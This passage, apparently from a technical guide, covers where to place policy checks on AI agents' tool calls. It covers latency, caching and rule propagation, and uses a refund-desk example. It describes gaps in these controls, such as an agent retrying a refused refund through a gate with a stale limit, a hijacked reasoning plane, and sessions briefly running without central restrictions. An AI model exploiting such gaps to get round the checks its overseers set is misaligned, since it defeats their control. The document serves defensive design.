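An organization can use both central and local policy engines. Yavatkar and colleagues described such a mix in the internet document RFC 2753 (2000), designed for routers that reserve network capacity for users. They suggested making decisions centrally for rules that apply across the whole network, and locally for rules that depend on changing conditions at one router.

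Here are the framework's steps for the $80 kettle refund at 12:01, at a gate that hasn't yet received the new limit:

1. Gate 3 receives the tool call and builds a request with the agent's identity, the order number and the amount.
2. The gate's configuration lists the rules to apply locally, here the role and the limit per refund. The local decision point still has the $500 limit, so it returns a partial result of "yes".
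3. The gate sends the full request and the partial result to the central decision point. The centre applies its own rules, including the $50 limit, and gets "no". It then combines the two results, and since the shop requires both to be "yes", the outcome is "no".
4. The centre returns this final decision, and the gate blocks the refund.

The old limit at gate 3 does no harm because the centre checks the whole request again. If the shop had set the centre to check only the daily cap, to save work, the customer would have received the $80.

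At gate 7, which already has the $50 limit, the local result is "no". The framework allows the gate to stop there but requires it to report the refusal to the centre. In the shop, these reports would show the finance team that one agent keeps asking for refunds above the limit.

This shortcut is optional, and it can cause wrongful refusals when the manager relaxes a rule. Suppose the manager restores the $500 limit at 15:00 and gate 7 misses the update. The gate then refuses a valid $80 refund, and the centre can't correct the mistake because the request never reaches it. A shop that wants to avoid this could send local refusals to the centre as well, but that would increase traffic.

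The gate has to contact the centre even if a request arrives without any of the information that the rules use. Otherwise, a sender could avoid a rule by leaving out the field that triggers it. The framework also requires the gate to report back when the centre allows a request but the router has no capacity for it. In the shop, the centre might allow a $40 refund that the payment service then rejects because the customer's account has closed. Once the gate reports the rejection, the centre can add the $40 back to the day's allowance.

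Under these rules, only refusals get faster, because every refund the shop pays still waits for the centre. A shop that wants faster payments has to let the gates approve some refunds on their own, for example within a share of the daily cap. The framework allows this, since the router can also contain a full decision point.

The centre may also send a notice at any time to change an earlier decision. This suits network reservations because they last for a while, and the centre can end one when the user's credentials expire or their credit runs out. It can have the router warn users that a reservation may end in ten minutes. If an agent opens a firewall port for an hour, the centre can reverse that decision in much the same way. A notice can't recover a refund that has already been paid, so it would help only if the payment were still in a queue.

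### Central rules with local engines

Two designs from 2026 combine central and local parts in other ways. Tallam notes that companies already have several systems that can block an action, each with its own rules. A network firewall, an identity service, a check on the agent's machine and a data filter may each approve an action that breaks a rule none of them could apply alone. Tallam's architecture therefore makes the decision in one "reasoning plane" and carries it out in four "enforcement planes" for network, identity, endpoint and data.

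For a $40 refund, the reasoning plane would decide once and send four instructions. The network would open the connection to the payment service, and the identity service would issue a short-lived credential for this refund. The endpoint system would confirm that the agent's container is in an approved state, and the data system would limit the agent to this customer's order. Policy determines which of these steps must succeed before the refund goes ahead. For low-risk actions, some steps can finish after the action, and a failure triggers a reversal.

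Despite the single decision, Tallam puts the reasoning plane next to the agent rather than in one central engine, either as a sidecar or inside the agent's process. This avoids a network trip at each of the seven points, but the refund desk could then have 200 engines, and the noon change would have to reach all of them.

Tallam writes that a takeover of the reasoning plane would be "catastrophic" because the attacker would control every decision. This is a good reason to run the engine in a sidecar rather than in the agent's own process, although the architecture permits both. The separate identity service gives some protection if an agent skips the check, because the agent then never receives the credential, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the engine that determines what the service issues.

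The evidence for this design comes from Tallam's test of the policy engine's core, in which decisions took microseconds. The test did not include real agents or enforcement systems, and Tallam leaves testing the full architecture to future work.

Wang and colleagues designed their system for agents that change engineering models, such as the geometry of a cooling plate for a battery. They call it "logically centralized and execution-local". Central services manage the rules and their versions, while the gates run close to the agents and tools, as sidecars, local proxies or code inside the process. An agent can edit a candidate design through its local gate, but only a central service can make it the official version. Before doing so, the service compares the current official version with the one the evaluation relied on.

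This split is based on the consequences of an action. A mistake in a candidate wastes some computing time, whereas a mistake in the official version can affect the factories and suppliers that act on it. At the refund desk, an agent could prepare a refund after a local check, but the payment would need a central check.

Wang and colleagues distinguish their design from their implementation. They tested selected parts with open-source engineering tools and local databases, but not with a company's identity system or commercial product databases. They report 0 hazardous commits out of 29 and describe this figure as conformance to their specification on a closed set of cases, not as a probability of safety.

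Their failures are at least as useful for choosing where to put the decision point. In one test, the component that translates a tool's output for the policy check, called an adapter, reported a match although the system had already recorded a fact that contradicted it. The decision point then had wrong information, and moving it would not have helped. At the refund desk, a gate that read 8,000 cents as $80 on one route and as $8,000 on another would cause the same problem whether the engine was local or central.

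### Matching the placement to the rule

For the refund desk, the strongest arrangement is to keep the payment key at the 20 gates, check the role and the limit per refund there, and use a central counter for the daily cap. A library inside each agent can still help by refusing requests that are bound to fail early and explaining the refusal to the customer, but it is only a convenience, and the gate should repeat the check.

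The table assumes one sidecar, library or token for each of the 200 agents. A sidecar beside each gate would need only 20 copies.

| Placement | Who can bypass or alter it | Information available | Copies of the limit at noon | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote central service | Administrators, and agents with a route around the gates | Whatever the gates send, for all agents | 1 | The daily cap and single-use approvals |
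| Shared gateway | Administrators, and agents with their own credentials and another route to the tool | Tool calls through that gateway | 20, or 1 if the gateways share an engine | Payments and other calls to outside services |
| Sidecar | Agents whose calls don't have to pass through it | Whatever the agent's software sends | 200 | Quick checks on a platform that forces every call through the sidecar |
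| Library in the agent's runtime | Any code that runs in the agent's process | Plans, memory and arguments, where the framework exposes them | 200 | Early refusals, and catching honest mistakes |
| Signed token | Anyone who copies the token or obtains the signing key | What the issuer knew, plus the request | Up to 200, until the tokens expire | Delegation and short tasks under stable rules |

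## Measuring what a check costs in time

The position of the decision point also affects how long an agent waits for an answer. The wait has up to five parts:

- Travel: the request goes to the decision point and the answer comes back.
- Queueing: the request waits for a free thread, database connection or lock.
- Fetching: the engine collects the permission data that the rule needs, such as the agent's role.
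- Evaluation: the engine applies the rules.
- Logging: the engine writes a record of its decision before it answers.

A local engine removes the network travel but not necessarily the other four.

### Timing each part

Suppose gate 3 measures 40 milliseconds (ms) between sending the request and receiving the answer, while the central engine measures 28 ms between reading the request and sending the answer. The other 12 ms is travel time plus any wait before the engine read the request. The two clocks don't have to agree, because each machine subtracts two readings of its own clock. A team that looked only at the engine's figure would miss the 12 ms. Luu, in *Some latency measurement pitfalls*, recommends estimating such delays with traces, which follow one request across several machines.

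The team can isolate travel time by timing a request that needs almost no work. Shaw (2026) did this in *No Decision Without a Record* for the link to a decision point's database, where a trivial query took 1.11 ms.

The software a check passes through can add more delay than the distance it travels. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) compared four ways of intercepting calls under the same policy. The median check took 39.5 ms with a library in the agent's program and 91.8 ms through a gateway for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway's time for allowed calls includes forwarding them to the tool, but forwarding doesn't explain the gap, since denied calls still took 89.3 ms.

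Queueing appears only under load, so the tester should send requests at a fixed rate and time each one from the moment it was due to be sent. If the test program waits for each answer before sending the next request, it slows down along with the engine, and the queue never builds up. Shaw tested a decision point at fixed rates on a laptop. The median latency was 28 ms at 20 decisions a second, 35 ms at 60, 69 ms at 80 and 580 ms at 100. Much of the waiting was for the log. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so the system has to write them one at a time, and each write holds a database lock for about 13 ms.

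The refund desk would be close to that limit. If each of its 200 agents acts every three seconds, they send about 67 checks a second. Shaw's 99th percentile (the time within which 99 of every 100 checks finish) rose from 142 ms at 60 checks a second to 983 ms at 80. Giving each gate its own log would help, because separate logs don't share a lock. Sixteen writers with separate logs wrote 215 records a second, compared with 77 when they shared one log.

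A distant database makes the queue worse. Shaw's system makes four round trips to the database while it holds the lock. When Shaw added 50 ms of delay in each direction, those trips alone took 0.4 seconds, which limited the system to about 2.5 decisions a second. Of 1,415 requests from agents under enforced rules, only 173 got a decision.

Load tests also have to count failures separately. *ARACDE* (2026) tested a shared service running Cedar, which kept its 99th-percentile latency under 15 ms at 1,000 requests a second. Above 1,400 requests a second, 10.5% of requests failed. These failures sharply lowered the median latency, so a chart of medians alone would make the overloaded service look faster.

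The simplest way to measure how long a check spends fetching data is to remove the fetch in a test system and compare the times. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) did this with a broker that rechecks approved infrastructure changes just before it carries them out. For firewall changes on AWS, the broker took a median of 136.9 ms. Without the query for the firewall's current state, it took 51.6 ms, so the query accounted for 85.3 ms.

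To time policy evaluation, the tester loads all the data into memory and runs the engine many times. Tallam ran 20,000 evaluations of a policy with 32 clauses, and the averages ranged from about 5 to 15 microseconds (millionths of a second). An engine that reads its rules one by one slows down as the list grows. With the matching rule last, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) reports a median of 0.06 ms for 10 rules and 17.2 ms for 5,000. Cedar indexes its rules, and *ARACDE* found that Cedar's lookup time grew more slowly than the number of rules, up to 10,000.

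Starting an engine can take longer than running it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports 53 ms for a check by a cloud service, excluding network time from the client, and 174 ms for a local check. The local check was slower because of the overhead of a separate Python process. A local engine should therefore stay running between checks.

Logging took 12.9 ms of an average 28.6 ms in Shaw's system, or 45%. Shaw then let the database confirm each record before writing it to disk, which saved only 2.4 ms. Over five runs in which Shaw crashed the database with this setting, it lost seven decisions that clients had already received. It lost none with the slower setting, so the time saved did not justify the lost records, at least on the laptop Shaw used.

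### What published figures include

Zanzibar is Google's central authorization system, which answers permission checks for services such as Drive and YouTube. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) reports a median latency of 3.0 ms and a 95th percentile of 9.46 ms over a week of live traffic. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes a control layer for agents with a median latency of 12.4 ms. Fetching context took 2.1 ms of this, evaluation in Open Policy Agent 6.8 ms, a consistency check 2.3 ms, and hashing and logging 1.2 ms.

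| System | Delay | What the figure includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam's engine | 5–15 microseconds on average | Evaluation, with all data in memory | Travel, queueing and fetching |
| Zanzibar (Pang and colleagues) | 3.0 ms median, 9.46 ms at the 95th percentile | Fetching, evaluation and queueing under live traffic | Travel between the caller and Zanzibar |
| *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | 12.4 ms median | Fetching, evaluation and logging on simulated tasks | Travel from the agent |
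| Shaw's decision point | 28 ms median at 20 decisions a second | All five parts | Long-distance travel, since everything ran on one laptop |
| He and Yu's broker on Kubernetes | 28.2 ms median | A query for the target's current state, and a new credential | Queueing, since it handled one request at a time |
| He and Yu's broker on AWS | 136.9 ms median | The same steps, using AWS's services | Queueing, for the same reason |

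The longest time is about 10,000 times the shortest, but that ratio is a poor measure of the engines' quality. Even checks that take equal time can involve different work. Shaw's decision point and the Kubernetes broker both take about 28 ms. Shaw's spends nearly half of that on logging, and the broker spends 86% on the query and the credential, so a faster rule engine would barely speed up either one.

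### The cost of assembling the data

AuthZed, which sells authorization software, objects to how vendors advertise policy engines. Its *Policy Engines Don't Work for AI Authorization. Here's Why* (2026) cites evaluation times of 50 microseconds and 600 nanoseconds. AuthZed accepts these numbers but points out that someone has to collect all the data and deliver it to the engine before evaluation can start. The company gains if readers distrust policy engines, because its own product, SpiceDB, is a rival design, a central store for relationship-based control. But the measurements support its point about benchmarks, since the query for current state took 62% of He and Yu's total time on AWS.

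AuthZed also concedes that policy engines work well when the request contains everything the rule needs, which is nearly true for the limit per refund. The objection applies to the rule that ties each refund to a support case, because the gate must first look up who is handling the case.

The usual solution is to keep a copy of that data beside the engine. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) gives policy retrieval times of 5–50 microseconds from memory and 50–300 microseconds from Redis, a fast data store. A list of 200 agents and their open cases would easily fit in memory. But the copy goes out of date whenever a case moves to another agent, and until the next update the gate still lets the previous agent refund that customer.

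A central relationship store still has to trade fresh data against latency. Most of Zanzibar's checks can use data that is at least ten seconds old, which is usually already in the same region. When callers needed fresher data, median latency stayed at about 3 ms, but the 95th percentile rose from 9.46 ms to 60 ms because many of these checks had to contact another region. A fair comparison between engines therefore has to set the same limit on data age for each engine and include the time to fetch the data.

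### What the delay adds to a task

Suppose an agent takes 50 actions to work through a batch of complaints, and the model takes 3 seconds to choose each action, for a total of 150 seconds of model time. If every action waits for a 30 ms check, the checks add 1.5 seconds, or 1%. Checks of one second each add 50 seconds, or 33%. The broker's 137 ms would add 4.6%. The percentage is the time per check divided by the model time per action, so it is the same for a task of 500 actions.

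Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, measured a similar case in a system companies use to share trade data. Checking every action added 20.4 ms per call and 1,019 ms over a plan of 50 steps. They accept that this may be too slow for long plans. If an agent thinks for 3 seconds before each step, the checks add less than 1% to the running time. But if ordinary software runs the 50 steps without calling the model in between, the extra second could easily double it.

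A refusal takes much more time than a check because the model has to propose another action. In tests of *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, evaluating the rules took under 1 ms, and intercepting and logging the call added 15–45 ms on one of the two benchmarks. Each blocked action added 4.4 to 10.7 seconds on average, depending on the model and the benchmark. With a fixed list of allowed tools, agents sometimes retried until they reached a limit of 200 attempts. Leaving out data to speed up the engine may therefore increase the total time if the engine then refuses valid refunds.

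### Slow answers in long tasks

The more checks a task requires, the more likely an agent is to encounter a slow one. If 1% of checks are slow and each check is independent of the others, a task with 50 checks has a 39.5% chance of including at least one slow check (1 − 0.99^50). If 200 agents each run such a task, about 79 of them will encounter one.

The same arithmetic is well known from search engines and other services that send one request to many machines at once. Brown's *Tail latency* repeats an example from Dean and Barroso's 2013 article "The Tail at Scale", in which each request goes to 100 machines. If each machine is slow once in 100 requests, 63% of users' requests are delayed. Those users wait only as long as the slowest machine takes, while an agent that makes its checks one after another waits for the sum of their times.

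The harm from slow checks depends on how slow the slowest 1% are. At 20 decisions a second, Shaw's median latency was 28 ms and the 99th percentile was 57 ms. A check at the 99th percentile therefore takes 29 ms longer than the median, which nobody would notice in a 150-second task. If slow checks took 10 seconds, the average task would lose 5 seconds to them, and some tasks would lose 20 seconds or more.

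Slow checks are rarely independent. When the database stalls, every agent waits at the same time. This clustering usually keeps the share of tasks that hit a slow check below 39.5%, but a task may hit several in a row. The team can see this by recording each task's total checking time as well as the percentiles for single checks.

One remedy is hedging, or sending a second copy of a request to another server if the first server is slow to answer. *The tail at scale*, a commentary on the same article, quotes a Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers. Sending the second copy after 10 ms cut the 99.9th percentile latency from 1,800 ms to 74 ms and added only 2% more requests. Zanzibar hedges its database reads but not the checks its servers pass to one another, because some checks need far more work than others and hedging would duplicate the ones that need the most. At the refund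 desk, hedging is safe for reading a role but risky for updating the daily cap. Two copies of a $40 request could reserve $80 unless both have the same request number and the counter ignores the duplicate.

### Reusing earlier answers

The gate can avoid most of the delay by storing a decision and reusing it for a set lifetime. Lee and Lee found that storing decisions for five seconds cut the added time from 20.4 ms to 0.04 ms per call. But after they withdrew a permission, the gate allowed 99 more actions, and the first refusal came after just over five seconds instead of 34 ms. With a lifetime of 30 seconds, it allowed 591 more actions.

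Storing whole decisions would not help much at the refund desk. Nearly every refund has a new order number and amount, so the same request would seldom recur, and a repeat might be a duplicate that the gate should refuse. It is more useful to store answers to the parts of a check that repeat, such as whether a role may use the refund tool. Zanzibar also breaks checks into parts, but a server that receives a part from another server finds the answer in its cache only 10% of the time. The cache is still worthwhile because it stops popular items from overloading single servers.

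Gates can also share authorization decisions with each other. In *Cooperative Secondary Authorization Recycling*, Wei, Ripeanu and Beznosov (2007) proposed that application servers store the authorizations they receive and share them with the other servers, which would hide network delays and failures of the central server.

The effect on the refund desk can be large. Suppose each agent needs the role check every three seconds, the agents' requests are evenly spread, and an answer lasts five seconds:

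- If the gate stores a separate answer for each agent, every second check finds one, a hit rate of 50%.
- If it stores one answer for the role, its ten agents share it, and 16 of every 17 checks find one, or 94%.
- If all 20 gates share the answer, the rate is 99.7%.

A shared answer must keep its original expiry time. Otherwise, the gates could keep passing an old answer around indefinitely.

*Authorization recycling in RBAC systems* (Wei, Crampton and colleagues, 2008) applied the idea to role-based access control, where a gate can also work out answers to requests it has never seen. An "allow" means that at least one of the agent's active roles has the permission, and a "deny" means that none of them does. If an agent whose only active role is refund-agent may issue refunds, so may an agent with that role and others active. If an agent with the active roles order-search and catalogue may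 not issue refunds, neither may an agent with only one of those roles active.

The gate can also combine stored answers. Suppose it has stored an "allow" for an agent with the roles refund-agent and order-search, and a "deny" for an agent with only order-search. The permission must come from refund-agent, so the gate can allow any agent with that role. This reasoning fails if a role can also remove permissions, as it can through a "forbid" rule in Cedar.

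A change to a role makes only some of the stored answers wrong. If an administrator takes the refund permission away from refund-agent, every "allow" that relied on this role becomes unsafe, but each "deny" is still correct. If the administrator gives the permission to another role, the stored refund denials for that role become wrong, but each "allow" is still correct. Moving agent 12 out of refund-agent affects none of the answers about roles, although the gate must learn that agent 12 no longer has the role. The manager's change at noon doesn't affect them either, as long as the gate checks the amount separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists removing stored decisions correctly as one of the field's open challenges, because delegations, tools and context can all change during a task.

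Combining old and new answers can cause a more serious error. Suppose the gate has stored a "deny" for refunds by order-search, and the administrator then gives order-search the refund permission. When an agent with the roles order-search and catalogue requests a refund, the central engine now returns "allow". The gate combines this with the outdated "deny" and infers that catalogue has the permission, so it starts to approve refunds by agents that should only edit product pages. To prevent this, the gate can store the policy version with each answer and combine only answers from the same version.

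## Getting rule changes to local gates

The manager's new limit takes effect at a gate only after the new copy has arrived, passed the gate's checks and replaced the old one. The propagation delay includes all three steps, and a failure at any of them can leave the gate on the old limit.

### One update, step by step

Open Policy Agent distributes rules in bundles, which are archive files that contain rules, permission data or both. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* documents how they work. At the refund desk, an update would go like this:

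1. The finance team changes 500 to 50 in the file of limits and gives the change a new policy version.
2. The team tests the rule on known cases. A $50 refund should pass, and refunds of $50.01 and $80 should fail.
3. A build tool computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of every file in the bundle and signs the list of hashes with the shop's private key.
4. The team publishes the bundle on a web server.
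5. The engine at each gate downloads the bundle.
6. The engine checks the signature with a public key that the shop installed beforehand, and compares every file with its hash.
7. The engine replaces its old rules and data with the new ones, without restarting.
8. The engine reports which version it is now using.

Without the signature, an attacker who took over the web server could publish a limit of $50,000 and all 20 gates would accept it. The shop has to configure every gate to require a signature, because otherwise the engine activates unsigned bundles. A valid signature doesn't prove that a bundle is current, because the engine ignores the signing time. Yesterday's bundle, with the $500 limit, would still pass.

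The engine activates a bundle as a whole because a partial update can be worse than none. Suppose the team renames the field "per_refund" to "standard_limit" in both the rule and the data. A gate with the new rule and the old data would look for a field that doesn't exist, and every refund would fail. If a bundle fails verification or activation, the engine reports an error and keeps the old bundle, so the gate continues to work but still applies the old $500 limit.

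In the last step, the team checks whether the change has arrived. According to Open Policy Agent's *Status*, each engine reports its active version, any errors, and the times of its last successful download and activation. If gate 7 downloaded a bundle at 12:01 but last activated one at 09:00, it received the new limit but couldn't load it. A gate that has lost its connection reports nothing, so the team should count the change as complete only when all 20 gates have reported the new version, and set an alert for any that haven't.

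### Polling, long polling and push

In polling, the engine requests a new bundle from the web server at intervals. Each request includes a tag that identifies the bundle the engine already has. If the bundle hasn't changed, the server sends a short "not modified" reply. The default wait between requests is 60 to 120 seconds, according to Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*.

A shorter polling interval delivers rule changes sooner but creates more traffic. Twenty gates that poll every five seconds send four requests a second, which any web server can handle. He and Yu warn that thousands of engines polling this often would put a significant load on the central service. At this interval, 5,000 engines would send 1,000 requests a second.

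Long polling reduces the delay and the traffic. The server holds each request open until it has a new bundle or a time limit passes. With a limit of 10 seconds, the 20 gates send about two requests a second, and a new bundle goes out almost at once. If the server doesn't support long polling, the engine goes back to ordinary polling, so a team that turns it on should still measure the delay.

With push, the centre starts the transfer. OPAL, an add-on for policy engines, keeps a connection open between a central server and the client program that manages each engine. When someone saves a rule change to the shop's code repository, the server sends a notice over these connections, and the clients load the new version.

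A gate that is offline when a notice goes out may miss it. If the gate also polls, its next successful request fetches the latest bundle. A sensible design uses push for speed and also polls every minute or so in case a notice gets lost.

Sending only the changes creates a similar problem. Open Policy Agent has delta bundles, which contain edits to the data instead of a full copy and save traffic when the data is large. But delta bundles can't be signed, and the engine doesn't save them to disk. Suppose the noon change goes out as a delta bundle and gate 3 restarts at 12:30 while the web server is down. The gate loads the last full bundle it saved, which sets its limit back to $500. The shop can prevent this by publishing a full bundle straight after the delta and checking that every gate has saved it.

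### How long polling takes

Suppose a gate polls every *T* seconds and the rule changes at a random moment between two polls. The wait for the next poll is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*, so it averages *T*/2. Downloading, checking and activating the bundle takes a further *d* seconds. If a cache between the server and the gate can keep serving an old bundle for *C* seconds, that adds to the longest delay:

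- average delay without such a cache = *T*/2 + *d*
- longest delay = *T* + *d* + *C*

He and Yu measured this delay with their broker, which polled for withdrawn approvals every five seconds. The formulas give an average of 2.5 seconds and a maximum of 5 before transfer time, and the measured figures were 2.6 and 5.2 seconds. The broker's stored copy also had a five-second lifetime, but this didn't add to the delay because each poll replaced the copy. If a web proxy in front of the gate keeps serving the same bundle for 60 seconds, a gate that polls every five seconds can be 65 seconds behind, plus transfer time.

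With Open Policy Agent's default settings, a rule change waits about 47 seconds on average for the next check if every interval between checks from 60 to 120 seconds is equally likely. This is slightly more than half the average interval of 90 seconds, because a change is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one.

A team that wants to know when a rule change will reach every gate should use the longest delay rather than the average for one gate. Suppose the 20 gates poll every 60 seconds, three seconds apart, with gate 1 at 12:00:03 and gate 20 at 12:01:00. At 12:00:15, gates 1 to 5 enforce the $50 limit and the other 15 still allow $500. Gate 3 refuses the $80 kettle refund, but if the agent tries again and a load balancer sends the second request to gate 7, the refund passes and the customer gets the money. Half the gates have the new limit after 30 seconds, but it takes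 a full minute to reach all 20.

The shop can avoid the split if the manager decides on the change in advance. At 11:00 the team sends out a rule that contains both limits and the time the second one starts. Every gate then switches at noon by its own clock, so any remaining difference comes from the clocks. This doesn't help with a change that has to take effect immediately.

### When the data travels separately

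A gate can have the latest rules and still decide from old data. Open Policy Agent's *External Data* compares five ways to supply data to a local engine:

| Route | How far behind the data can be | Possible use at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| A signed token that comes with the request | As old as the token | The agent's role |
| The gate adds the data to its query | As old as the gate's own copy | The region of the order |
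| A bundle | The time to reach the web server, plus the polling delay | The limit per refund |
| Another program pushes the data to the engine | The time to reach that program, plus delivery | Which agent is handling which support case |
| The engine looks it up during evaluation | No delay | The price the customer paid |

The lookup gives the freshest data, but each decision that needs it depends on the network. The engine's built-in lookup function also doesn't retry failed requests. Pushing suits data that changes often, as AWS's *Retrieving external data for a PDP in OPA* also advises, but the shop would have to supply the program that sends the changes.

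Delays add up when a change is copied more than once. In Open Policy Agent's example, the web server copies data from its source every five minutes and the engines poll the server every two, so a change can take seven minutes to arrive. The noon change could be delayed in the same way if the manager enters the limit in a finance system that the web server reads every five minutes. At 12:04, a dashboard that compares the gates with the web server could show all 20 gates as up to date while they all still allowed $500. To catch this, the team has to compare the gates with the finance system.

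Putting rules and data in one bundle guarantees that they match, though both may be out of date. Separate bundles let gates fetch data more often than rules. Diamond Light Source, a British research facility, keeps its permission data in a separate bundle. Its *Configure OPA* recommends polling for that data every 10 to 60 seconds and for the common rules every 30 to 120 seconds.

The drawback is that either bundle may load first. If the team renames the limit field, a gate on Diamond's schedule could load the new rule up to a minute before the data that rule needs, and it would refuse every refund until the data arrived. The team can avoid this by first publishing data with both field names, then publishing the new rule, and removing the old name only after every gate has reported that it has the new rule.

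### Delays in a coding agent and a cloud service

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also works from local copies of central rules, called managed settings. An organization can use them to forbid the agent from reading password files, for example. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, the program fetches the settings from a server at startup and checks for changes every hour. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes two faster routes. The program checks every 30 minutes for changes to settings distributed through a company's device-management system, and it reloads a settings file whenever the file changes.

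Claude Code keeps a copy of the settings it fetches. At the next launch, it applies most of them immediately and fetches fresh ones in the background. A new machine has no copy, so if the developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings. If they don't arrive in time, or if the developer had already signed in, the session opens and runs briefly without the central restrictions. An administrator can require a fresh copy at every launch, in which case Claude Code exits if it can't get one.

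Some changes take effect later than the hourly poll. A change of model takes effect at the next launch. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work. In an interactive session, a new hook runs only after the developer approves it.

Claude Code also treats errors differently from Open Policy Agent. If part of an update is invalid, it applies the valid settings and drops the invalid ones, replacing some of them with a stricter value. This way, a typo in one setting can't delay an urgent ban in another. But the machine may end up with a combination of rules that nobody tested, which is riskier when the rules depend on each other, as the limit and the refund rule do.

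Google Cloud's access-control service, which decides what accounts may do in the company's cloud, has delays of minutes to hours. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives separate times for editing a policy and for changing who belongs to a group:

| System and route | Average or typical delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| He and Yu's broker, polling every 5 seconds | 2.6 seconds, measured | 5.2 seconds, measured |
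| Open Policy Agent, default polling | About 47 seconds plus transfer, calculated | 120 seconds plus transfer |
| Claude Code, device management | 15 minutes, calculated | 30 minutes |
| Claude Code, settings from Anthropic's server | 30 minutes, calculated | 60 minutes, or more if the change needs a restart or approval |
| Google Cloud, policy edit | 2 minutes | 7 minutes or longer |
| Google Cloud, group membership | Several minutes | Hours or longer |

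Google adds that removing an account from a group is generally slower than adding one. Removals are more often urgent, so an administrator who needs to stop an agent's account quickly is better off editing a policy to deny it access, then removing it from the group afterwards.

### A bad update that spread in seconds

Fast distribution also spreads mistakes. On 12 June 2025, one policy change caused a worldwide outage at Google Cloud. The change passed through Service Control, which checks requests to Google's services against quotas and other policies.

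The fault had been there for two weeks. Google began releasing new code for additional quota checks on 29 May, one region at a time, according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the rollout. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* calls this code dormant. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the code didn't handle errors properly and wasn't behind a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects or regions at a time.

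At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update wrote a quota policy with blank fields to the database. The database replicated this policy worldwide within seconds, according to the copy of Google's report on Ventrata's status page. In every region, Service Control read the policy, tried to use a value that wasn't there, and crashed repeatedly. GitLab's *Incident Review* reports that GitLab's disruption began five minutes after the change and lasted 2 hours and 56 minutes.

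Google recovered by bypassing the faulty check. Most regions came back within two hours, but TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* reports that recovery took much longer in us-central1, where the policy database became overloaded. The refund desk could have a similar problem on a small scale if all 20 gates restarted and requested full bundles at the same time. A short random wait before each request would spread the load.

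BTW Media observes that services running on settings already in place held up better than operations that needed a new decision. This partly supports using local engines, but they can still all fail together. Service Control already ran separately in each region with a regional copy of the policies, and it failed everywhere because every region received the same bad data. Similarly, a bundle that crashes one of the shop's engines will probably crash all 20.

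Open Policy Agent has a similar pitfall, because a delta bundle with an empty list of changes deletes all of the engine's data. If the shop's update program sent an empty list whenever nothing had changed, every gate would lose its list of roles and refuse every refund.

### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, the team sends an update to a few gates, checks the results and then sends it to more. At the refund desk, gate 1 could get the new limit at noon, gates 2 to 5 at 12:10 and the rest at 12:20. At each stage, the team checks status reports, crashes and the share of refunds that the gates refuse. A bad bundle caught at the first stage would stop only gate 1 and its ten agents instead of all 200 agents.

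Google rolled out its code in stages, but not the policy data that triggered the fault, so a team has to stage both. It also has to make sure that the first gate applies the new rule to a request. If no customer asks for more than $50 through gate 1 in the first ten minutes, the lower limit is untested, and the team should send an $80 test request.

Staging a rule change requires sending different versions to different gates. Anthropic's web console for managed settings can't do this yet because it applies the same settings to everyone in the organization. An administrator who wants to start with one team has to give that team its own settings file or device profile, or run a gateway that delivers settings by group.

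If an update is wrong, the team rolls it back by publishing the earlier rules again, which take as long to arrive as any other update. An engine automatically keeps its old bundle when a new one fails to load, but a bundle with a typo such as $5 instead of $50 can still load.

Restoring an old bundle can undo changes that the team wants to keep. Suppose the team removes agent 12's role at 12:05, then restores the 11:00 bundle at 12:10 to fix a mistake in the limit. Agent 12 can then issue refunds again. Building a new bundle with the earlier limit and the current roles is safer.

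### A faster channel for urgent revocations

If someone is misusing agent 12, the shop can't wait 20 minutes for a staged rollout. It needs a second channel that carries only revocations. A mistaken revocation can block valid refunds but can't allow forbidden ones, so the shop can reasonably send revocations to every gate at once. A malformed message could still crash the engines, as the blank fields did at Google, so each engine should check the format first and keep its previous revocation list if the check fails.

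He and Yu use a revocation counter that is separate from the policy version. The central service records the counter's current value in each approval it issues, and raising the counter cancels every earlier approval. Polling a single number adds little overhead, but the method can't cancel one approval without cancelling all the others.

The refund desk could instead keep a short list of blocked agents in its own bundle and deliver it by long polling. Open Policy Agent lets a bundle declare which part of the data it owns, so this one would replace only the list. It should be a full bundle, since a delta bundle can't carry a signature. The refund rule then needs two more conditions:

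```
    data.revocations.loaded == true
    not input.agent in data.revocations.agents
```

The second line refuses any agent on the list. If the list hasn't arrived, Rego finds no match, so this line alone would let every agent through. The first line prevents this by making the rule fail until the bundle with the list has loaded.

Meanwhile, the team can remove agent 12's role through the ordinary staged route. Once all 20 gates have reported that they have the bundle without that role, the team can take the agent off the list.

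## Limiting the harm from stale rules

While a policy change is on its way, some gates decide from old information. They can make a stale allow, which lets through an action that the current policy forbids, or a stale deny, which blocks an action that it permits. At 12:00:15, a gate that still has the $500 limit makes a stale allow when it refunds the $80 kettle. If the manager restores the $500 limit at 15:00, a gate that still has the $50 limit makes a stale deny when it refuses the same refund.

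Old permission data also causes both mistakes, even at a gate with the latest rules. If a supervisor moves agent 12 to another support case, gate 3 still lets the agent refund its previous customer and blocks refunds to the new one until the change reaches the gate.

A stale deny usually only delays the agent, which can try again, whereas a stale allow may let through a wrong payment that the shop never recovers. For some protective actions, a stale deny does more harm. If a security agent has just received permission to close a firewall port during an attack, a gate that still applies the old rule refuses the request and gives the attacker more time.

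A gate can catch its stale denies by sending every deny to the centre, but it can't tell its stale allows from correct ones. The shop therefore has to either check every allow against fresher information or limit how much an agent can do between checks.

### The new-enemy problem

A stale allow is especially harmful when someone has already relied on the change. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem, and Google designed Zanzibar to prevent it. Here is how it could happen at the refund desk if a server's copy of the permission data is seven seconds old:

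| Time | Event |
|---|---|
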